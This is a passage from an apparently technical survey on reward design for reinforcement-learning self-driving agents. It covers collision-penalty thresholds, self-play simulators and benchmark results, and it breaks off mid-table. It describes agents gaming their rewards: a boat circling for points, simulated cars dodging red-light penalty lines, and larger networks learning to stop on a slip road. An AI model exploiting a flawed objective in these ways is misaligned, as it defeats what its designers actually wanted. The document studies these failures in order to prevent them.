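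CaRL's reward fails the ordering check. On the 1 km routes used for training, the threshold C/r is 1/100 km, or 10 metres per collision. The driving score that CARLA uses to rank systems has the same fault. It multiplies the completed share of the route by a factor for infractions, so a car that crashes halfway scores higher than a parked car, which scores 0.

CaRL nevertheless had far fewer collisions than earlier reinforcement-learning agents on the same test. A crash ends the episode, so an agent that can drive the whole route loses all the remaining points by crashing. The fault would show when there is no safe way to continue. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the road halfway, and the car can either wait until the episode ends or try to squeeze past. Waiting earns nothing more. Squeezing past earns 50 points if it works and loses 1 if it doesn't, so it scores better on average unless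 the chance of a crash is above 98%. With the discount factor used in training, the rest of the route is worth only about 10 points, but the limit is still 91%.

The other reward comes from *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), a study of cars trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. A car gets 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches, and it has up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart at the speed limit. It loses C(1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. C varies at random between 0 and 1 from car to car during training, and is 1 during evaluation.

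Take C = 1, eight waypoints and a collision at 10 m/s. The collision costs 2 points. A successful drive then has a return of 8 × 0.25 = 2, and a crash after four waypoints has a return of 1 − 2 = −1. If the parked car gets 0, the reward passes the ordering check. The indifference point is

p = [0 − (−1)] / [2 − (−1)] = 1/3

which is one success for every two crashes. At 10 m/s the route is about 400 metres long, and the car covers one route length per collision, so the threshold is 0.4 km. This calculation leaves out several small rewards for moving, facing the right way and staying near the lane's centre. At their largest values they lower p only to about 0.32.

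The same reward would fail the check on a longer route. With 16 waypoints, the car would collect 2 points before crashing halfway and lose 2 in the crash, so crashing would tie with staying parked. The threshold would still be 0.4 km per collision, because both the points and the distance would double. A designer who compares rewards from different tasks should look at the distance per collision as well as the ranking of outcomes. Sisask and colleagues also include expected rewards from after the time limit, as if the drive continued, but this doesn't change the threshold.

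At 10 m/s, any car with C below 0.5 has the wrong order, since the penalty for crashing is smaller than the 1 point it has already collected. This is deliberate, because Sisask and colleagues wanted traffic that included some reckless drivers. In their set-up, a collision doesn't end the drive for these cars.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues, 1 km route | 49 | 0 | 100 | 10 m per collision |
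| Sisask and colleagues, 400 m route | −1 | 0 | 2 | 400 m per collision |

Both thresholds are below that of LeTS-Drive, so newer training methods have not made the rewards stricter by this measure.

### Would a strict reward keep the car parked?

Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the collision penalty small, so that the agent doesn't lose points for starting to drive before it has learned how. Their reason is the main objection to the risk check. If the penalty is as large as it should be, the agent correctly learns early in training that staying parked is better than driving badly, so it never gets the practice it needs.

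Suppose a beginner crashes every 100 metres, driving earns 1,000 points per kilometre and a collision takes away 2 million points. The beginner earns only 100 points between crashes, so parking is far better. By the shortcut formula, driving becomes the better choice only when the car covers 2,000 km between collisions, which means crashing 20,000 times less often.

Knox and colleagues reply that a lenient penalty doesn't solve this for long, because the right penalty depends on how well the car currently drives. In the example, the beginner sets off only if the penalty for a collision is below 100 points. Once the car covers 10 km between collisions, the designer can raise the penalty to almost 10,000 points and the car will still set off. A penalty chosen for the beginner would be far too small by then. The true reward describes the task, so it shouldn't depend on the driver's skill.

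Knox and colleagues suggest two ways to train under a strict reward. The agent can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, such as one copied from human drivers, or it can train with the temporary hint from the previous section, a collision penalty that starts small and grows. They did not test either method under a reward that passes their checks, and they list such a demonstration as future work. Until someone demonstrates this, the objection remains a practical difficulty, but it doesn't show that a lenient reward describes what people want.

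A designer can also keep a lenient training reward and apply a strict standard to the finished policy before it goes on the road. This protects the public from a bad policy, but it doesn't train the agent to wait rather than attempt a risky manoeuvre.

### Loopholes, gaps and overlaps

One way to find a loophole is to estimate the returns of two drives, one containing some undesirable behaviour and the other changed as little as possible to remove it. If the drive with the undesirable behaviour has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. For example, the first car could wait through a green light while an otherwise identical car drives on.

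Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that the researchers who designed the rewards had already noticed any such loopholes during training and adjusted the reward until they went away. Smaller loopholes, like the one that kept the rally car in the middle of the track, are harder to notice.

A designer can also check a reward without training an agent, by writing a bad policy by hand and seeing how it scores. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) did this for two simulated humanoid robots that were supposed to walk and crawl. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the training method was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple scripts, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned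 about as much reward as the trained policies, so the reward was at fault.

A missing outcome is easier to overlook because it doesn't appear in the formula. If a reward counts progress but not the passengers' comfort, the agent has no reason to avoid harsh braking. To find such gaps, the designer can list what people want from a drive and check that the reward has a term covering each item. The Tartu reward, for instance, has no term for giving way at a stop line. Sisask and colleagues knowingly left it out because they had no general way to calculate whether a car had given way, and their trained cars gave way inconsistently. When the list of missing outcomes is too long, a designer can penalise the agent for any change to its surroundings, but Knox and colleagues warn that this carries some of the same risks as shaping.

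Overlapping terms count the same outcome more than once. For example, a reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills penalises a door dented in a crash twice. Removing either term would leave something out, because the collision term also covers injuries and the repair term also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and damage to the car itself. The designer can then drop the last part, which the repair bill already includes.

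### Tuning a reward by trial and error

The researchers who wrote eight of the ten papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight papers used some version of the same method, which was to write a weighted sum, train an agent, watch what it did, and change the weights or the terms until the driving looked satisfactory.

Tuning a reward by trial and error fits it to the conditions of the trials. Weights that work for one algorithm after a day of training may not work for another algorithm, or for the same one after a week. Designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, so they don't test the reward under the conditions in which they use it. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward suits the algorithm the designer tuned it with.

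Some tuning is legitimate. Hints are part of the training method, so a designer may adjust them freely as long as the true reward stays separate. A designer who watches the car brake hard at every junction may also realise that comfort matters and add a term for it. Knox and colleagues accept such a change if its only purpose is to measure the task better.

Since the survey, researchers have handed much of this work to language models. In a typical system, the model writes several reward functions as code, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six of these systems on simulated robots. The candidate rewards can produce very different results. When a system called Eureka wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, training with the best one led to success in 89% of attempts,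 while training with the worst led to no successes.

Further rounds helped less and less. According to the study, this was because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly improved the results. A higher score didn't always mean better behaviour. In one task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reward even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

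One of these systems, CARD, automates the ordering check. It keeps recordings of earlier attempts and, before training with a new reward, tests whether that reward scores the successful attempts above the failures. For a driving reward, the recordings would need to include attempts where the car stayed parked as well as crashes, or the check would miss the fault in the CARLA reward.

### From a yes or no to a score

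Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the ordering check into a number. (Knox is one of the co-authors.) A person ranks several drives, the designer calculates their returns, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the two orders agree:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

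Suppose a person ranks success first, parking second and the crash last. The original CARLA reward ranks success first but puts the crash above parking, so P = 2, Q = 1 and σ = 1/3. The toy car's first reward ties success with parking and puts both above the crash, so P = 2, Q = 0, X = 1 and σ = 2/√6, or about 0.82.

The person can also rank gambles, so the comparison can include the risk check. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, success has a return of 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an average return of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. If the person would rather leave such a car parked, the reward ranks one of the six pairs in the wrong order, and σ is 0.67. Without the gamble, σ would be 1.

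The coefficient stays the same when the designer multiplies the whole reward by a positive number, or adds potential-based hints if all the drives start in the same way. This is useful because neither change affects which policy is best. The designer needs a person's ranking of the drives, but no true reward for comparison. However, the coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so swapping two almost equally good drives lowers it as much as ranking a crash above a parked car. The result also depends on which drives the designer includes.

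Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps by asking 11 people who work with reinforcement learning to choose between reward functions for a test problem called Hungry-Thirsty. When participants had the coefficient, they picked a reward that trained a good policy 41% more often than when they saw only the reward functions. They also reported less mental effort, and 82% preferred having the coefficient. The differences were statistically significant, but the group was small and the task did not involve driving. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), covers using it to tune rewards and to learn them from people.

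### Putting a price on every outcome

The checks can show that a collision penalty is too small, but they can't determine how large it should be. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the return is the expected change in net profit for everyone the drive affects. Some trained agents already use such rewards in fields where money is the goal, such as share trading and tax collection. For outcomes without a market price, designers could estimate what people would pay to get or avoid them.

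Suppose each kilometre of travel is worth 50 cents after fuel and wear, and the average collision costs everyone involved $20,000. By the shortcut formula, driving is better than parking if the car covers more than 40,000 km between collisions. Both prices are invented, but even if each were off by a factor of ten in the direction that lowers the threshold, it would still be 400 km, which is hundreds of times stricter than any of the nine rewards in the survey. Designers who choose weights by watching an agent have no similar limit on their error, and could be wrong by a factor of a million.

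Deaths are harder to deal with. In 2020 the US government valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. With the same 50 cents per kilometre, driving would break even at one death per 23 million km. Many people would object to calling that rate acceptable, and economists meant the $11.6 million figure for comparing small changes in risk.

Prices also change over time and differ between places. If the price of fuel doubles, the best way of driving may change. Knox and colleagues point to *multi-objective* methods, which keep outcomes such as fuel and time separate during training and combine them afterwards. The owner could then update the prices without retraining the car from the beginning.

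Even correct prices might be hard to learn from. At 10 m/s and ten steps a second, the car in the example earns a twentieth of a cent per step, while a fatal crash costs about 23 billion times as much. An agent would receive a tiny gain on almost every step and, very rarely, an enormous loss. It would have to drive a great deal to learn how its steering affects the chance of that loss.

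## Training a real car, and training millions of simulated ones

An agent needs far less driving to learn from frequent small mistakes than from rare disasters. In 2018, for example, Kendall and colleagues, a team at the British company Wayve, taught a two-seater electric car to follow a lane with less than 200 metres of practice. They describe this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a real car.

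### Fifteen minutes on a private road

The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took control or the car went faster than 10 km/h. Without discounting, the return is proportional to the distance the car covers before the driver steps in. The agent needed no map and no measurement of its position in the lane, because the driver's interventions supplied that information. The speed limit mattered because a reward for speed encourages a car that can reach 80 km/h to go as fast as it can without leaving the lane.

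The discount factor was 0.9, so the agent looked only about ten steps ahead. At ten steps a second, the rate in the paper's system diagram, that is about one second, or less than 3 metres at 10 km/h. This is enough for staying in a lane at low speed, but not for planning a turn.

In the experiment, the car drove on a 250-metre stretch of private road, with one camera on its roof and all the computing on board. After each episode the safety driver steered the car back to the middle of the lane, which took about 10 seconds, while the computer spent about 25 seconds updating the networks with DDPG. Some episodes ended for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as another driver wanting to use the road. The safety driver could delete those episodes so the agent didn't learn from them.

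Kendall and colleagues compared two versions of the agent. One worked directly from the camera's pixels. The other first compressed each image with a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to reduce an image to a short list of numbers from which it can roughly reconstruct the original. They also tested random steering and a car that drove straight ahead at a constant speed.

| Policy | Training | Distance driven in training | Takeovers in the test | Metres per takeover |
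|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | none | 34 | 7 |
| Straight ahead | none | none | 11 | 23 |
| Learned from pixels | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 299 m | 1 | 143 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | 196 m | 0 | no takeovers |

The straight-ahead result shows that the road had enough bends to require steering. The table gives the best result for each version, so it doesn't show how often a new attempt would succeed. Compression had made little difference in the team's simulator, where the images were much simpler than those from a real road.

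Kendall and colleagues named two limits of their reward. First, it doesn't include a destination, so an agent with a choice of roads could avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK. Second, the car gets less feedback about its mistakes as it improves, and almost none once it rarely needs its safety driver. During the 11 episodes, feedback was frequent because the car covered only 18 metres per episode on average.

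### Traffic made of copies

Feedback is extremely sparse for a competent driver. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. At 50 km/h, that is nearly two years of nonstop driving. A simulator can cover the same distance in minutes by running thousands of cars at once, and its crashes harm nobody.

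Most simulators built for this purpose don't render camera images, because doing so would make them too slow. Instead, they give the policy a list of nearby vehicles, lanes and traffic lights, with their positions and speeds. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.3 million steps of driving per second on one graphics processor for such a simulator. Simulators that render realistic images, such as CARLA, run at tens of frames per second.

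The simulated car also needs other traffic. Recorded vehicles don't react to it, and vehicles that follow hand-written rules are too predictable. In self-play, the policy being trained drives every car in the scene. Each car has its own position, destination and reward, but the experience of all of them is used to update the same network. As the policy improves, the traffic becomes more demanding without anyone having to design harder exercises.

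Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who worked at Apple, did this at a very large scale in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. It runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users, on altered copies of eight maps with 136 km of road in total. A machine with eight graphics processors simulates 7.2 million km of driving per hour, at less than $5 per million km. The full training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days, so at that rate the computing cost less than $8,000. They trained the policy with PPO, using no human driving data.

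Some skills appeared only after a great deal of training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of a highway to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward without colliding, but only the cars on the right got through. After 100 billion, all the cars got through.

As Kendall and colleagues had described, the learning signal becomes sparser as the driving improves. Once the cars drive well, most steps are routine, so the critic predicts their outcomes accurately and their advantages are close to zero. GIGAFLOW discards every step whose advantage is below 1% of the recent maximum, which removes about 80% of the data and more than doubles training speed.

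### One policy for many rewards

GIGAFLOW's reward is a weighted sum. The car earns points for reaching waypoints and its destination, moving forward, and staying aligned with the lane and near its centre. It loses points for colliding, leaving the road, accelerating harshly, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and each time step in which it is moving.

Designers normally pick one set of reward weights and train a policy for it. GIGAFLOW instead draws most of the weights at random for every car at the start of each episode and adds them to that car's observations, a method called *reward conditioning*. The policy learns which behaviour suits each set of weights. Without the extra input, it could learn only one behaviour for all of them, and because the reward is a weighted sum, the best one would be to drive as if every weight had its average value.

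An engineer can change how the trained car drives by adjusting its reward weights, without retraining it. Lowering the weight on red lights, for example, makes the car more likely to run them. The method also makes the traffic more varied. Some cars drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the flow. Each car observes its own weights but not those of the others, so it has to be ready for any of these behaviors.

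The designer still has to decide which weights match what people want. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a similar reward and published the weights for three driving styles. All three give 1 point for reaching the goal. The penalty for a collision at speed v is 0.2 + 0.1v points in the aggressive style and 3 + 0.1v in the normal one, which comes to 1.2 and 4 points at 10 m/s. Suppose a car can reach its goal only by forcing its way through a gap. If the collision penalty is C points, the attempt is worth making when the chance of a collision is below 1/(1 + C), ignoring the other terms. At 10 m/s, this limit is 45% for the aggressive style and 20% for the normal one, and even 20% is more risk than any passenger would accept.

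The cautious driving style collided slightly more often than the normal one. Both have the same collision penalty, but the cautious style has to reach its goal at a lower speed and loses more points for harsh acceleration. Distelzweig and colleagues think that hesitating in dense traffic provokes dangerous situations.

GIGAFLOW limits red lights in training to ten seconds, because running a long red light can be the best policy for an agent that discounts future rewards. The trained cars still wait at much longer lights. One likely reason is that the network has no memory, so it can't tell a short wait from a long one. The simulator also makes up to 5% of the cars blind to other vehicles at times, and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason, so that the rest learn not to depend on other cars driving perfectly.

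### Three million kilometres between incidents

In a long test in its own simulator, the trained policy drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. That is over three times the distance between police-reported crashes for American drivers, but the conditions were much easier. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set every car's weights to put safety first, reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movements, and let the cars act more often. A careful copy of the same policy drove every car, and none of the cars relied on cameras, which can miss pedestrians.

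The policy did worse in traffic it did not control. In Waymax, a simulator based on recordings from Waymo's cars, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. Most happened because another vehicle swerved into the car or the scene began with a collision already under way. The researchers judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Each scene is less than 100 metres long, so the total distance is under 4,410 km, and the policy caused at least one avoidable collision per 880 km or so. Five is a small sample, and the scenes were not chosen to represent ordinary driving, so this isn't a crash rate for real streets either. But it is thousands of times worse than the rate in GIGAFLOW's own traffic, which shows how much the results depend on the other drivers.

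On nuPlan, the benchmark based on recorded traffic, GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 out of 100 and CaRL scored 93.1. Despite the small margin, GIGAFLOW's result is the more impressive because GIGAFLOW had not trained on nuPlan's maps.

### Good at driving among copies

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether self-play prepares a car for other kinds of traffic, using a set of tests they call BehaviorBench. They trained one policy with a simple reward, which covers only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and another with a complex reward, which also covers comfort, lane position and most of GIGAFLOW's other terms. Each policy trained for 100 billion steps, about a tenth of GIGAFLOW's total, with fixed weights.

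The policy trained with the simple reward caused almost no collisions when it drove among copies of itself. It caused about ten times as many among cars controlled by the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), a standard set of rules for following a lane and keeping a distance from the car in front. Further training brought no steady improvement. The complex reward led to the same pattern with an even larger gap, so adding terms to the reward did not help.

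In self-play, the other cars run copies of the same policy, so a car may learn to pull out because the other car always brakes. This fails when it meets a driver who doesn't brake. Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW in Tartu but got lower scores, and they also found that their cars relied too much on others to cooperate.

BehaviorBench also shows that a high score on a standard benchmark can be a poor measure of how well a planner deals with other drivers. The comparison includes PDM, a rule-based planner that can't change lanes. At each step, it predicts that the vehicles around it will keep their speed for four seconds, tries out 15 ways of continuing along its lane, and picks the best. The last three columns of the table show scores on 1,000 scenes that the researchers selected because they require a lot of interaction. All scores are out of 100.

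| Planner | nuPlan | Among IDM cars | Among self-play cars | Among recorded cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following with collision checks (PDM) | 92.1 | 24.0 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| Self-play with the simple reward | 67.2 | 46.7 | 59.5 | 38.8 |
| Both combined | 92.5 | 48.5 | 59.4 | 41.7 |

PDM scores much higher than the self-play policy on nuPlan, but much lower in the interactive scenes. The self-play policy loses points on nuPlan mainly for comfort and for getting too close to other vehicles, neither of which its reward covers. PDM also does somewhat better among self-play cars, although it never trained with them, so part of the self-play policy's advantage there comes from easier traffic. The combined planner uses PDM until all 15 of PDM's options fail, then switches to the self-play policy.

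BehaviorBench gives a scene 0 points if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. A car that crashes therefore scores the same as one that stays parked, whereas CARLA's driving score can rank the crash higher.

Distelzweig and colleagues regard GIGAFLOW's random weights as an effective but resource-intensive way to narrow the gap between kinds of traffic. Random weights also create a new problem, because the designer must choose the range to train on.

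More varied roads help as well. Cornelisse and colleagues trained self-play policies on different numbers of maps, then tested them among IDM cars. The policy was at fault for a collision in 43% of scenes after training on 10 maps, 29% after 100, and 6% after 1,000. Going from 10,000 maps to 50,000 brought no further gain. Human driving data helped when maps were scarce. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of it lowered the rate from 29% to 17%.

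### Adding road works and jaywalkers

Wu and colleagues, most of them at Applied Intuition, published TerraZero in July 2026. It uses a reward like GIGAFLOW's, again with random weights that the policy observes. But in addition to copies of the policy, its simulator includes cars controlled by IDM or a planner like PDM, parked vehicles, crash sites, road works and pedestrians who cross without warning. TerraZero uses recordings of human driving only for their maps.

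TerraZero scored 94.2 on nuPlan. It scored 70.9 on InterPlan, a set of 80 nuPlan scenes modified to include rare and difficult situations. The best earlier planner had scored 63.7 on InterPlan, and PDM had scored 42. A single trained network achieved both of TerraZero's scores, though the team chose separately for each benchmark the reward weights that the network received as input.

The InterPlan result is more informative than the nuPlan result, where PDM comes within about two points of TerraZero. But the training covered much of what InterPlan tests, including road works, accident sites and jaywalkers, which TerraZero generates for practice. The policy also trained on nuPlan's maps and among cars controlled by IDM, which controls the other vehicles in nuPlan's reactive test. BehaviorBench found that policies do best in the kind of traffic they trained in, so results with other kinds of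 driver would also be useful.

TerraZero adapted well to unfamiliar roads. A policy trained only on American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where people drive on the left, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. Another policy, trained on only five artificial towns, did nearly as well across all the test cities as those trained on hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues found that many maps were needed, but five towns may have been enough here because a town in a simulator can contain many kilometres of road, while a map from a recording may cover only a few streets. TerraZero also varies the traffic and destinations in every episode.

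### From a list of objects to a camera

A policy that reads exact positions from a simulator can't drive a real car by itself, because a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. Training a large camera-based network by reinforcement learning is very slow. Two systems from 2026 therefore train a small "teacher" from reward, with access to the exact positions, and train a camera-based "student" to copy it.

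Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained their teacher by self-play with a GIGAFLOW-style reward and random weights. The student then drove every car in a simulator that draws the world as simple boxes and strips. From each situation the student reached, the teacher drove on in a parallel copy of the simulation, and the student learned to reproduce the teacher's path. The training data therefore include the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to, which reduces the main weakness of copying. Finally, the researchers retrained only the image-processing part of the network, using matching pairs of simulated and real pictures.

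They tested the student in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets as realistic images. The student completed an average of 50% of each route and got a driving score of 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained on human driving. On the most difficult scenes, the network trained on human driving scored higher, with 32.5 against 21.6. These scores are much lower than those on nuPlan, where the policies receive the positions of other vehicles directly.

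*DriveZero* (2026), a September report from the carmaker Xiaomi's electric vehicle division, gives its teacher the reward

r = h + (1 − d)(g + (q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆)/110)

Here h is a penalty for a serious failure such as a crash, and d is 1 if such a failure ends the episode and 0 otherwise. The car can collect the bonus g, for reaching the goal, only once. The six q values, each between 0 and 1, rate safety, obedience to rules and comfort. An episode lasts at most 110 steps, or 22 seconds, so perfect ratings throughout add up to 1 point. Because the ratings are multiplied, a car rated 0.5 on two of them and 1 on the rest gets a quarter of the points for that step. CaRL's reward multiplies its soft penalties in the same way.

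The teacher scored 94.3 on nuPlan's reactive test. The student, which uses only cameras and learned from no human trajectories, scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that compares planned paths with recorded traffic. The human drivers in the recordings scored 94.8. The separate ratings show where the difference comes from:

| Rating | Human driver | DriveZero student |
|---|---|---|
| No collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
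| Staying on the road surface | 100 | 99.4 |
| Keeping clear of imminent collisions | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Total | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The student beats the human drivers only on progress and does worse on all three safety ratings. Its total is higher because of how the benchmark weights progress against safety, so the result doesn't show that the student drives more safely than a person. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the student, because the other vehicles repeat what they did around the human driver, so the human can't collide with them. In HUGSIM, where the car's decisions affect what happens next, the student scored 46.6, which is better than the student of Rowe and colleagues but far from perfect.

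### What companies report about real roads

All the results since 2025 described above come from simulators or recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that they worked entirely in simulation, and that claims about the physical world must wait until someone transfers such a policy to a real car. In the earlier Waymo study, Lu and colleagues combined imitation with a reward and also measured failures in simulation. Kendall's group did use a real road, but the car learned there from scratch, and only settings such as the learning rate came from the simulator.

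Cameras are one obstacle to the transfer, and the car itself is another. Wu and colleagues randomise how strongly their simulated cars respond to the controls, but they say this doesn't fully cover tyre grip, suspension or air resistance. *SPACeR* (2025) names the difference between self-play and human behaviour as one of the main challenges for real-world use, because a policy that maximises its reward may act in ways that people don't expect. SPACeR adds a reward for driving like a large model trained on human data. TerraZero, which uses no human data, almost matched SPACeR on a test of realistic traffic (0.740 against 0.741), although its simulated cars strayed further from the paths that people had taken.

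Two companies say they use self-play for vehicles on real roads. *DriveZero* says Xiaomi uses self-play for real-world deployment because other cars controlled by the policy react more naturally than recorded or rule-based ones. The benefit on nuPlan was small, which *DriveZero* attributes to the benchmark's Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) traffic.

The other is PlusAI, which develops software for self-driving lorries. Its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SuperDrive, a system built on more than 7 million miles of expert human driving. Self-play adds practice with rare events. For example, engineers can instruct 60% of the simulated vehicles to change lanes at the same moment. The company says the reward is for safe, steady progress, but gives no formula. On the road, the learned planner proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions and other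 basic constraints before the lorry follows one.

PlusAI says that SuperDrive's safety is "now moving beyond human capability", but it gives no figures for crashes or takeovers. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles crash less often than American drivers, a company would need at least 2.5 million km of driving on comparable roads without a police-reported crash. American drivers have one such crash per 829,000 km, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have about a 5% chance of covering 2.5 million km without one.

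## How trained agents exploit the gap, and how it shows

A hobbyist trained a small robot car to drive around an apartment without hitting anything. The car moved at a fixed speed of about 40 centimetres per second, and the agent chose the steering angle ten times a second from a camera image. An accelerometer detected collisions. The agent received a penalty for each collision and 0 for every other step, and it first learned to drive in tight circles.

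No policy can score above 0 under this reward. A car can score 0 by circling in an open space or by touring the whole apartment without a collision, but touring is much harder to learn. The hobbyist added a small penalty that kept growing until the car drove straight, and limited how fast the steering could change. The car then drove straight for longer and avoided some obstacles, but it still hit ones it had not met in training.

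OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat that also went in circles. In the video game CoastRunners, players try to finish a boat race ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used those points as the reward, assuming the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared a while after each hit, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them again. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

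The robot earns only as much reward by circling as by driving well, while the boat earns more by circling. A designer can't see this difference from the scoring rule alone. *AI Finds A Way* points out that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or if there had been no lagoon. A designer therefore has to check a reward together with the environment where the agent will collect it.

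### Red lights and stop signs in Tartu

The self-play cars that Sisask and colleagues trained on a map of Tartu show the same problem on a realistic road network. The researchers tested the cars in CARLA and watched recordings of their failures. On one standard set of routes, the network they examined most closely completed 84% of the distance but committed so many infractions that its driving score was only 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW.

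In the training simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the intersection. A car that touches the line while the light is red loses up to 1 point, as much as it earns for four waypoints. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars moved into that lane, drove around the end of the line and entered the intersection on red without a penalty.

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and found this trick in about 16% of them. In the other 84%, the light turned red after the car had crossed the line. The training reward permits this, but CARLA counts it as a violation unless the car is completely inside the intersection when the light turns red. Counting all 110 violations as reward hacking would therefore overstate the problem about sixfold.

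GIGAFLOW's cars almost never ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe it models lights and penalties much as they do. They don't explain the difference. GIGAFLOW's network is about ten times larger and had far more training, so here the more capable agent exploited the gap less, if the gap existed at all.

The stop signs have a simpler explanation. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, and the researchers wanted cars to stop only when they had to give way, so the reward has no penalty for crossing a stop line. CARLA does penalise it. The researchers watched 117 of these violations:

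| What happened at the stop sign | Share |
|---|---|
| No other vehicle was there, or none that the car had to deal with | 62% |
| The car gave way, but stopped before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car didn't stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

To test whether the cars used the stop lines, the researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way, even though the other car had the stop line. When the researchers removed the stop lines from what the cars observed and ran the same encounters again, the behaviour changed in only one of the 63. The cars had observed the lines throughout training, but nothing in the reward encouraged using them.

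The reward also accounted for pedestrians only as things a car might hit. The cars stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing in 39% of tests. In tests where the pedestrian was already walking, the cars drove across in front of them 15% of the time.

### Nine flawed rewards on purpose

These cases came to light by accident, so they don't show how often a flawed reward leads to bad behaviour. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this deliberately in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote a true reward for each of four simulated tasks and designed nine proxy rewards with known flaws. They then trained agents with networks of different sizes on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest.

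The tasks were controlling some of the cars in highway traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, flying a plane in the video game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. The proxies contain three kinds of error:

- *Wrong weights*: the proxy covers the right outcomes but gives one of them too much or too little weight.
- *Wrong concept*: the proxy measures something else in place of what matters, such as average speed in place of travel time.
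- *Wrong scope*: the proxy measures the right thing in only some places or at some times. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
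| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
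| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to worse results on the true reward as the networks grew, and in four of those the decline was sudden. Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights led to worse results, compared with three of the four with a wrong concept, but nine cases are too few to establish a rule.

### The car that stopped merging

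In the third traffic case, the agent controls cars that must join a busy highway from a slip road. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the slip road and stay there.

An example with invented numbers shows why this earns more reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the slip road. If that car merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30. The last column gives the average time for a three-kilometre trip, counting the stopped car's trip as ten minutes.

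| What the car on the slip road does | Average speed | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
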